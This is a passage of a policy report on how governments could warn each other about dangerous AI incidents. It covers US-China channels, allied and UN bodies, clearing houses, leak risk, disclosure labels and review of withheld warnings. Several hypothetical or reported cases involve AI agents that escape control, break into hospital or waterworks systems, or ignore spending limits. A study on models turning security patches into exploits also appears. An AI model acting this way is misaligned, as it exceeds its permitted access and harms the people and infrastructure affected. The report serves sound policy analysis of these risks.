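Chinese scholars writing about the channel mostly favour limited, practical cooperation. Xiao argues that it should exist alongside competition and can begin before the two countries trust each other. A text from CISS, the centre at Tsinghua University where Xiao works, identifies two areas where neither country gains from silence. One is cyber incidents that a distrustful government might misread as deliberate escalation. The other is the chance that AI will let a small group, or even one person, do biological work that once needed an advanced state laboratory.

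These arguments are close to Beijing's official position. In July China was seeking technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz, and in September Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to guard against the malicious use of AI.

Technical talks are appealing after Geneva, where experts on one side faced diplomats on the other. Engineers can agree on the format of a notice, or on how to identify a model from its traffic, without settling anything else. Brookings wants the two governments to address issues including open-source models, China's access to American models, export controls on AI chips, and whether other countries should join. Any of these could delay a political negotiation for years, but the governments don't have to resolve them before a duty officer in one capital can warn a counterpart in the other.

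Engineers cannot decide, however, to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure at one of their country's leading companies, and asking a minister each time would bring back the delay. Politicians therefore need to approve in advance a short list of facts that duty officers may send on their own authority. The contents of the first notice described earlier would be a good starting point.

### Concessions and one-sided definitions

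Some Americans worry that China will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh take this worry seriously and think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, because then neither will hold up the channel to gain an advantage elsewhere.

They see signs of this. Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump administration's view of frontier AI, and it worried Chinese specialists. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has stressed the danger of losing control of technology.

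Later events are only weak evidence either way. The September agreement also included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, so outsiders cannot tell whether either side made concessions to get the channel. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Xi still met Trump three days later, which suggests that Beijing had not made better access to chips a condition for contact on AI. A firmer test will be whether China starts staffing the channel while those restrictions remain.

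The definition of what triggers a notice could also favour one side. If the trigger were the theft of model weights, nearly all the notices would go from Washington to Beijing, because the leading American developers keep their weights secret, while many of the best Chinese models are free to download and so don't need to be stolen. A trigger based on criminals' misuse of a model would have a similar result, because developers seldom see how their models are used on other people's machines.

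The trigger proposed earlier, a developer's system breaking into a computer in the other country, would be fairer because the duty would fall equally on both governments. It would still not cover open-weight models run by third parties. For those, China could offer something different, such as help identifying which model an attacker had used.

### Accusations of copying

The worst quarrel between the two countries over AI is about copying models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The distiller obtains a large number of the original model's replies, but never its weights. Companies often distil their own models, but American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs.

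A memorandum from the White House's science office, NSTM-4, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, according to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai. The memorandum urged government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence and coordinate their defences. The analysis describes it as part of growing US pressure for tighter controls on China.

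The accusation may make American companies hesitate to give their government details of an incident if they expect those details to reach Beijing, since an account of how a model got round its safeguards could also help someone extract its abilities. If a model's weights are stolen, nobody may know at first whether the thieves are criminals, who would fall within the channel's scope, or people working for a Chinese company, whom a prompt notice to Beijing might alert. Washington would probably wait until it knew more, and lose the advantage of speed.

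Both governments also suspect that talk of AI risk is a tactic. In September Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while Chinese officials and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as scaremongering to keep America ahead, according to ChinaTechNews. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent, the channel's main American advocate, said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

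The two governments could still notify each other about a runaway agent, since such a notice concerns neither country's trade secrets. But they should explicitly exclude distillation from the channel and argue about it elsewhere. Otherwise the United States might use its first message to accuse China of theft, and Beijing would have little reason to answer later ones.

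## Telling allies, international bodies and the public

A government can tell a close ally much more than a rival, because the ally is more likely to keep the secret and to help. It can tell an international body or the public only what it is willing to let spread. The choice of recipient affects how the information can be used, how likely it is to leak, how fast it arrives, and who is left out.

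The risk of a leak rises steeply with the number of states that receive a secret. Suppose each government that receives it has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is then 1 − 0.99^*n*. If the United States told its four Five Eyes partners, the chance would be 4%. If it told all 192 other members of the UN, the chance would be 85%. The real figures would differ because some governments keep secrets much better than others.

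### Close allies

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Its members have secure networks and staff with security clearances, so a warning can arrive within hours of the decision to send it. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 through classified channels like these.

The partners are much less specific in public. In June 2026 the heads of their cybersecurity agencies jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. They urged organisations to assess their risks, put basic security first and give their security chiefs enough authority and resources. NCSC NZ's summary, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, mentions no particular model, flaw or incident. The advice may persuade a company's board to spend more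 on security, but it gives technicians nothing specific to block or repair.

Some allies are adding channels just for AI. The Cabinet Office says the British and Canadian institutes will explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests under their October agreement. Staff exchanges could help in an emergency, because an official who has worked at the other institute knows whom to call. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Britain agreed in November to work more closely on AI security with Norway, which is outside the Five Eyes.

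Still, an ally generally has no right to a warning. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a political dispute. Governments that receive intelligence also usually need the sender's permission to pass it on. If the United States told Canada about a danger to hospitals in Kenya, Canada would usually need American permission to warn Kenya. This rule makes governments more willing to share with their allies, but it leaves other countries dependent on the original sender.

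The rule does not prevent every leak. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Russia secrets from a system that Canada shared with its allies, and went undetected for more than four years.

### The network of AI institutes

The institutes that test AI models have a group called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a greater focus on the science of measurement.

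The members' first joint test, in October and November 2024, shows what they share. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public question sets covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, technical staff met every week and recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They also compared two software platforms for running the tests.

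Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one of them cuts off long answers. A government that receives a foreign test result therefore needs to know how the testers got it before deciding whether to worry.

Later exercises dealt more directly with real dangers. One, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member except the United States as a participant. Another exercise, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

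In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The document, meant for independent evaluators, covers how to choose tests, record their settings and bring out everything a model can do, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a note by Britain's AI Security Institute.

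The members have therefore mostly shared methods. Their first test used a model that anyone could download, so it revealed no company's secrets. The network cannot require developers to provide models or members to share results, and under Thurnherr's tiers, results from before a model's release would not be shared with it. Common methods would make a later warning easier to understand, but the network would need duty officers and secure messaging before it could send one.

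Members also meet in pairs. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 attendees, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

### The European Union and the G7

The European Union is the only one of these recipients that can compel companies to answer. The AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can demand documents from a developer, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses.

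Information flows less reliably from the AI Office to national governments. Suppose a Portuguese authority investigating a medical system built on an American model cannot get the information it needs about the model. Under article 75 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. That may be quick enough for investigating an accident, but is far too slow for an attack that is still spreading. Governments also meet in the European AI Board, where each member state has one representative.

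The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the break-ins of July 2026, but it is unclear what the Commission told the 27 member governments. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. Brazil or Kenya could therefore seek such an agreement and receive some of the reports that American companies send to Brussels, though the Act does not require the EU to share them.

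The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, relies on voluntary reports. In 2023, it drew up a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. The OECD has since turned the code into a questionnaire, and in April 2025 it published answers from the first 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions cover how a company assesses risks, protects its models and handles incidents.

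The answers describe a company's procedures, but nobody has to prove that the company follows them. A ministry choosing between two suppliers can use the answers to compare what each has promised. It will not learn from them that one supplier lost control of a model last week.

Some G7 governments want to go further. In June 2026 the group's leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. By September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

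### The United Nations

The UN can reach nearly every state, but its two new AI bodies work slowly. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on non-military AI once a year and cannot demand data from companies or governments. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the panel's work to structure the second meeting. Even if that happens, a danger discovered this winter might not reach the agenda until the middle of next year.

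People in science and industry have asked the UN for quicker ways to share information. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. States could adopt either proposal without a new treaty, but they would have to agree on who would run the system.

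Since May 2024, the UN has kept a directory of officials whom other states can contact about serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have named a diplomat or a technical expert, and the UN sends test messages to check that they reply. The directory does not relay warnings, and listed officials have no duty to answer a real one. They may also know little about AI, but a cybersecurity official is still the right person to tell if an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network.

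The table compares these channels with publication.

| Channel | What recipients can do with the information | Risk of a leak | Speed | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Act on sensitive details | Low | Hours | All but five states |
| Institutes' network | Compare test methods and results | Moderate | Months | China, all of Latin America, and all of Africa except Kenya |
| EU reporting | Investigate and fine developers | Moderate | Days to reach the AI Office, longer to reach national authorities | States outside the EU |
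| G7 company reports | Compare companies' procedures | None, because the reports are public | Months | No state |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Agree on the evidence | High | About a year | No state |
| UN contact directory | Respond to an emergency | Depends on the recipient | Minutes, if someone answers | States that have named no contact |
| Publication | Anything the details allow | Certain | Minutes | No state, but nobody has to read it |

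### One clearing house or many channels

A clearing house is a central office that receives notices and forwards them to everyone who needs them. States can instead warn each other directly.

A clearing house would need only 193 links to connect the members of the UN, whereas a separate channel between every pair would require 18,528 channels (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* states). This comparison exaggerates the clearing house's advantage, because most warnings would come from the few states that host frontier developers. If only the United States and China sent warnings, 383 channels would connect them with each other and with everyone else. With a good directory and a standard form, a duty officer could also write to a hundred governments at once.

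A better reason for a clearing house is that it can combine information held by different states. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, country A knew about the theft and country B knew about the break-ins at its hospitals. Staff who receive reports from both might connect them, even if A would never have warned B directly. They can also remove a state's name before sharing a report, which should make governments more willing to report embarrassing failures.

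A clearing house would also help states that have little contact with each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital in Iran, the United States would have no embassy there to deliver a warning. Switzerland represents American interests in Tehran and could pass on a message, but that arrangement wasn't designed for urgent warnings, such as when an agent is still copying files.

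A clearing house that stored everyone's reports would attract spies. In January 2020 The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, reported that hackers had broken into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna the previous summer. The UN had not told the public or most of its staff. A government that knows this will think carefully before sending the UN details of an unfixed flaw. Senders would also have to limit each notice to what they would tell the member they trust least, so the notices would tend to be vague.

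States would have to agree on who hosts the office and pays for it, which could take years. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives little reason to expect a quick deal. States might even set up two competing offices. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh favour a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, and note that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If some states reported to a Chinese-led body and others to a G7 one, neither body would see the whole pattern.

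The leaders who signed September's call for control of frontier models want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. The signatories listed by Finland's president include Kenya, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. A clearing house without those two countries could still collect a good deal of information. Victims might report to it, as Hugging Face's public notice suggests, and the EU could share what American developers must tell the AI Office.

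#### Singapore's pilot

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test how to collect and exchange it securely. The pilot would help reveal practical problems before anyone built a wider framework. Wong compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

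Wong also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but businesses and governments that use the models see failures too. Singapore could learn about failures in its own hospitals without waiting for a report from the US government. A bank in Singapore and a tax office in Norway might each notice the same model ignoring a spending limit, and they could share what they saw without the developer's permission.

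The pilot would be voluntary. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said talks among experts would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

Twelve days later, the Paris signatories endorsed rapid alert systems built on existing incident-response arrangements. According to Government.nl, they also saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would let a state warn others before an incident. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris text lacks means of enforcement. The complaint is fair about warnings, because the text sets no deadline for them and no penalty for withholding them. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should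 help advance cooperation among middle powers, which could give the pilot a sponsor.

States can use both a clearing house and direct channels. The nuclear convention already allows a state to warn others directly or through the IAEA. For AI, a clearing house suits reports of near misses and finished investigations, which are more useful when combined and can wait a few weeks. Urgent notices should go straight to the affected state, with a copy to the clearing house, so that they aren't delayed if the clearing house is slow or distrusted. Details that would help an attacker should go only to the few recipients who need them.

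### Publishing instead

Publication reaches every state at the same time, including states in none of these groups. It can also reach someone the sender cannot identify, as Hugging Face's notice apparently reached OpenAI in July 2026.

Public information is also easier to check. A government that receives a secret warning has to trust the sender or run its own tests, which most states cannot do. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for example, sceptics could publicly debate the company's claims and Britain's test results. A minister in a country without access to the model could read the debate and form a view.

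The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. The text on Government.nl suggests the collection could include stress-test results and "red-teaming protocols", the procedures testers follow when they try to make a model misbehave. Some of those procedures would help criminals do the same, so the signatories will have to decide what counts as non-sensitive.

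Canada's institute has proposed as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI. Evaluators would withhold questions about weapons and hacking, along with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. This would keep the material from criminals and protect the tests. If the questions end up in developers' training data, a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers, and its score would no longer show what it can do.

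The drawback of publishing a warning is that attackers read it too. If it lists the addresses they are using, they can switch to new ones. An escaped AI agent with internet access might also find it. But a public warning with too little detail causes confusion, as happened over cryptography in December 2026.

Public notices are also easy to miss. A hospital administrator in Peru, for example, is unlikely to see a warning on an American company's blog. When a state knows which country is in danger, it should therefore warn that country directly as well as publishing a notice.

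### A state with no frontier developer

Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration but belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor the institutes' network. A country in this position might have a national cybersecurity team of six people, hospitals that use old software, and one company that carries most of its internet traffic.

A detailed report on a new model's hacking ability would be of little use to the team. If Britain said how many steps of a simulated attack a model had completed, somebody would have to work out what that meant for the hospitals. Britain would help much more by sending instructions that the team could forward to hospitals unchanged: disconnect machines running a certain version of a program, ask the internet company to block a certain kind of traffic, and ring this number if that does not work.

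The team also needs to know which warnings to deal with first. It could give the clearing house a list of the software in its hospitals and power stations and receive only the warnings that apply. However, anyone who stole the list would learn which flaws to look for, so the team might prefer to receive every warning in a standard format and search them on its own computers.

Some of the most useful warnings may need to go to companies abroad. A foreign network operator that carries the country's internet traffic can block an attack before it reaches the country. The team should collect these companies' night-time telephone numbers in advance.

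Sometimes a state needs help more than it needs information. In April 2022 a criminal group attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other government bodies, and on 8 May the president declared a national emergency. At the end of that month another attack forced the public health service to go back to paper records. Costa Rica knew it was under attack but needed specialists and tools, which the United States, Spain and Microsoft helped to provide. A warning to a state with little capacity should therefore come with an offer of help.

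Outside a crisis, such a state would benefit most from tests of the models its people use. It needs to know, for example, whether a chatbot that refuses English requests for help with fraud also refuses them in the languages its people speak. The institutes' language exercise is a template for such tests. But criminals could learn from a public report which languages have weak safeguards, so the developer should get the result first and have a short time to fix the problem.

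Qiao and colleagues want evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies to be available to more countries. With a little training, a team of six could use them to repeat a simple test on a new version of a model. The team could then report its own results to other states as well as receive theirs.

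## Security barriers: when a warning can itself do harm

Governments often give security as their reason for withholding a warning, and sometimes they are right. An information hazard is a risk that arises when information reaches someone who can use it to do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, limits the term to true information, which excludes the false alarms discussed earlier. He also points out that an attacker may not need details, because it can be enough to learn that something is possible or which of many known methods is worth trying.

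### Four ways a disclosure can hurt

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists the risks of joint AI safety research between rival states. The research might make everyone's models more capable, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other technology, or let the rival plant hidden flaws. Sabotage is less of a concern with a warning because it involves much less contact than joint research, but a warning can also reveal an intelligence source. The four examples that follow are invented.

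Most obviously, a warning can teach an attacker. For example, Country A might tell thirty governments that a popular chatbot will help write malicious software if asked in a certain way, and quote the wording. If an official in one of those governments forwards the message to a friend, it could be on a criminal forum a week later.

A warning can also help a competitor catch up. Suppose country A tells country B that a model became much better at hacking after its developer changed one stage of the training. If A also describes the change, B's developers can copy it and save a year of experiments.

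In the third example, A reports that an AI agent stopped the pumps at one of its waterworks by using the factory default password. Two hundred other waterworks in A have the same pumps and have never changed the password, so the report exposes a weakness in A's own systems.

Lastly, a warning can reveal how the sender got its information. Suppose state A tells state B that a gang will attack B's banks on Friday, and quotes a message that only three gang members have seen. The gang's contact in B's finance ministry passes on the warning. The gang realises that someone is reading its messages and replaces its phones, so A hears nothing about the next attack.

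In each case, the recipients could have managed without the harmful detail. B's banks needed the date and the target, but not the quotation. Sources are the hardest to protect by leaving out details, because even the bare fact may identify them. If only three people knew that the attack was due on Friday, a warning that gave only the date would still lead the gang to suspect those three.

### How likely a leak is

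The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, as the earlier comparison of the Five Eyes with the whole UN showed and as Thurnherr also warns. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 10 recipients (1 − 0.98^10) and about 45% with 30.

These figures may be too high or too low if leaks by different recipients are not independent. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare defences. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it in 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025), and all were subject to the Chinese law on reporting flaws to the government. If details escape mainly through that law, telling twelve of these companies is hardly riskier than telling one, and removing eleven would hardly reduce the risk.

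In the summer of 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked details of the flaws, but it has not said what it found.

Other links between recipients add to the risk. If ten governments read their warnings on one shared system, and there is a 5% chance that someone breaks into it, the chance of a leak rises from 18% to 22%. If each of the ten also passes the warning to four more agencies, fifty bodies hold it, and if each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 64%. Leaks are also harder to trace in a large group, which gives each member less reason to be careful.

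### When the benefit outweighs the risk

A government should share a warning when the harm that sharing would prevent is greater than the chance that sharing leads to a leak multiplied by the harm the leak would add.

*L* includes only harm that would not have happened anyway. If every serious attacker already knows about a flaw, a leak adds little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that disclosure most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A foreign intelligence service may have found the flaw already, and an amateur may not know how to use it, but a competent criminal gang would gain a lot.

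The table applies the rule to two invented flaws and thirty recipients, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking.

| | Flaw in a hospital program | Flaw in power-station controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | An update that takes a week to install | New equipment, installed over five years |
| Harm that sharing prevents (*H*) | €40 million | €10 million |
| Harm that a leak adds (*L*) | €20 million | €200 million |
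| Expected harm from a leak (45% of *L*) | €9 million | €90 million |
| Share with all thirty? | Yes | No |

A quick remedy favours sharing because recipients can do more with the warning, which raises *H*, and because leaked details soon lose their value, which lowers *L*. The hospital warning would be worth sending even if a leak were certain.

Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of a flaw with no quick remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only fully effective fix was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, which is expensive for a hotel and means losing the convenience of a master key.

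Officials will rarely know *p*, but they can divide *H* by *L* to find how high it can be before sharing does more harm than good. For the controllers, the limit is 5%. Two recipients with a 2% chance each of leaking the warning have a combined chance of 4%, just below the limit. If two such countries own most of the controllers, and warning them alone would prevent €9 million of harm, the sender should tell them, because the expected harm from a leak is €8 million.

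The rule treats harm in every country alike, but a government may care mostly about harm to its own country. The sender of the controller warning might bear much of the €200 million while other countries receive all the benefit. An official could also argue that *L* is close to zero because some other government will eventually leak the secret. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse among researchers. They think each researcher should ask what decision he or she would want the whole field to make.

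### Ways to warn without teaching

A sender can often lower *p* or *L* by changing what it sends, when, or to whom. Each such change makes the warning less useful to honest recipients.

#### Sending the remedy without the cause

A power company can act on "disconnect these controllers from the internet by Friday" without knowing why. Even rivals can share protective measures. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

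The recipient can no longer judge the danger for itself. The power company cannot tell whether its older controllers have the same flaw, or whether the danger justifies the cost of sending engineers to forty remote sites.

A software update can now quickly reveal the flaw it fixes. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether AI models could use a security fix to develop an attack on machines that had not installed it. Claude Mythos Preview did this for 8 of 18 fixes to Firefox and 8 of 21 fixes to Windows. The first Firefox attack took just under an hour. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes code changes before releasing them to users, who would have waited another 18 days for the repaired version. The Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each in computing fees.

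A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection, which the experiment left out. Still, once an update is public, keeping the flaw secret may delay a capable attacker by only a few hours. The sender might as well then explain the flaw to defenders, who need to know which machines to update first. Sending the remedy alone works better when the remedy does not change the faulty code, as when an operator unplugs a machine or blocks a type of traffic.

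#### Giving some recipients less detail

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. It now sends these companies only general information, six hours before its monthly updates. Companies with a good record and no reporting duty receive guidance 24 hours ahead, and the most experienced partners receive it five days ahead. A few invited companies help test the guidance.

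This protects the details but puts people who had nothing to do with any leak at greater risk. A clinic in Chengdu may rely on a company in the lowest tier, which now has a few hours to build a defence and no sample attack to test it on. The company cannot move to a higher tier by behaving well, because its tier depends on its country's law.

States could grade their warnings in the same way, using the levels of detail described earlier. If the sender words each copy slightly differently, it can also find out whose copy leaked, which restores some of the accountability that a large group of recipients would otherwise lack.

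#### Labelling the message

Cybersecurity teams already label messages to show how widely they may be shared, usually with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. TLP has four labels, one of which has a stricter version. The table shows what each label would mean if Kenya's national cybersecurity team received a warning about a program used in hospitals.

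| Label | Who else may see the message | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody | Nothing that involves telling the hospitals |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Check the team's own computers |
| AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Warn the hospitals that use the program |
| GREEN | The wider cybersecurity community, but not through public channels | Warn security staff across the country |
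| CLEAR | Anyone | Publish the warning |

AMBER is the most useful label for many warnings between states because it lets a national team pass a warning to the organisations it serves, which FIRST counts as its clients. A nervous sender may prefer RED, but then hospitals that the team serves stay unprotected until the sender lets the team warn them.

The labels depend on trust. They will stop a careful official from forwarding a warning by mistake, but they will not stop a spy. They are not a formal classification system, and they set no rules for encrypting or storing a message. They also cannot override a national law that requires the recipient to report what it learns.

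#### Waiting

The EU has written down when a national team may delay passing its counterparts a report of a flaw that attackers are already using. These reports go through a single online platform, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team wait if passing the report on would do more harm than good and handling labels would not reduce the danger enough. One of these conditions must also apply:

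- The maker expects to have a remedy within 72 hours. If it does not, the team must pass the report on.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack. The team may then wait until there is a remedy.
- The team can send part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to protect themselves. The rest follows once there is a remedy.
- The team is the go-between in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to release the information.

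If a counterpart has suffered a break-in or cannot keep secrets, the team may also withhold a report from it until it has dealt with the problem.

These conditions are sensible, but they allow a delay while somebody is already using the flaw. A hospital in Lisbon could be attacked through a flaw that a team in another capital had known about for days. Only the first condition has a fixed time limit. The second could justify months of silence if the maker never produced a remedy, although the regulation says a delay must last no longer than strictly necessary.

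Delaying disclosure is easier to defend when nobody seems to be exploiting the weakness yet. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes a computer simulation in which toxins redesigned with AI might have slipped past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. The researchers worked discreetly for ten months on a fix that went to manufacturers around the world, and published their paper in October 2025. Even then, they offered only tiered access to the data and methods, through a system that a biosecurity non-profit called IBBIS helps run, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. During the ten-month delay, scientists outside the project could not check the fix or look for similar gaps.

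#### Letting the recipient look

The sender can also invite the recipient's experts to examine the evidence at the sender's site. If country A said that an unreleased model could take over a company network, engineers from country B could watch a test in A's laboratory and see whether the claim was true, without receiving a copy of the model or the test.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could still learn what hardware it uses and how its owners protect it. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. For an AI test, the equivalent might be a bare room with A's computers, a list of questions agreed beforehand, and a one-page result that both sides approve before anyone leaves.

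B's engineers would have to accept that A controlled the demonstration and might have staged it. Arranging a visit also takes weeks, so this method suits claims about a model's abilities but is no use for an attack in progress. It also depends on some continuing goodwill. Microsoft let the Chinese government study its source code from 2003, and later opened centres in China where officials could check it for backdoors. Microsoft says nobody has visited one since 2019, and it has closed them.

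### Stopping "security" from excusing every silence

A government can cite security to justify withholding almost any information, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the evidence is secret. The national-security exception in the rules on transboundary harm can be abused in the same way. A state might say that it is protecting a source when it is really protecting a company from embarrassment, or keeping a flaw secret so that its own spies can use it.

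Independent review is one possible limit on delaying reports for security reasons. Under the EU regulation, a team that delays a report must immediately tell ENISA why and when it intends to pass the report on. ENISA normally also sees the report. In the most sensitive cases, it at first learns only that a report exists, what product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that someone has invoked security grounds. Even this limited notice is useful because it allows the reviewer to ask about the report later.

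States outside the EU have no equivalent of ENISA, but each government could appoint a reviewer with a security clearance, such as a retired judge, who does not work for any agency that might want to exploit the information. The reviewer would ask whether a less detailed warning, a stricter label or a smaller group of recipients would have been safe enough. An official who wanted to withhold the warning entirely would have to show that none of these options would have been. Adding a reviewer would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

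Secrecy could also expire on a set date unless an official renews it and gives new reasons. Each detail should have its own expiry date, because some need to stay secret longer than others. A flaw may need to stay secret for a few days, until an update is released, and a training method for perhaps a year, until competitors discover it themselves. An informant may need protection for life, so their name could stay secret for decades after the warning itself becomes public.

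A reviewer cannot act on a withheld warning that nobody reports. Governments could make hiding one riskier by depositing a hash of each withheld warning with the reviewer, much as Anthropic published hashes of flaws it was not ready to describe. When the text was released, anyone could check it against the hash to see what the government had known and when. If a government had clearly known about a danger but deposited no hash, it would have broken its promise, and other states could respond as Microsoft did, by giving it less detail and less notice in future.

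## Practical barriers: law, trade secrets, incentives and trust

A warning that is safe to send may still never reach the state that needs it. The government of the country where the danger arises may not know about it, or may have promised a company to keep it confidential. Reporting the danger may also do that country more harm than good, and the recipient may not believe the warning.

### Governments with nothing to pass on

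About six of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and at least one published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific case. The arrangements did not have to cover near misses. The researchers counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, so EU law could account for up to three of the six.

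Schwab and colleagues found similar gaps in the 20 jurisdictions they studied, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Ten had no domestic duty to report serious incidents. Two of these, France and Germany, relied on EU law, and the other eight, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had no duty at all. None of the 20 had a binding duty to report near misses.

Many existing reporting duties are incomplete. To be enforceable, a duty has to specify who receives the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due, and what happens to those who do not report. Of the 27 provisions the researchers found, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these come from EU law, and the third applies only to Brazil's courts.

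Some countries use an existing channel to report AI incidents. South Korea's AI law creates no channel for incidents, but separate guidelines call for financial companies to report serious ones to their financial supervisor. If a bank and a hospital use the same faulty model, the guidelines cover only the bank.

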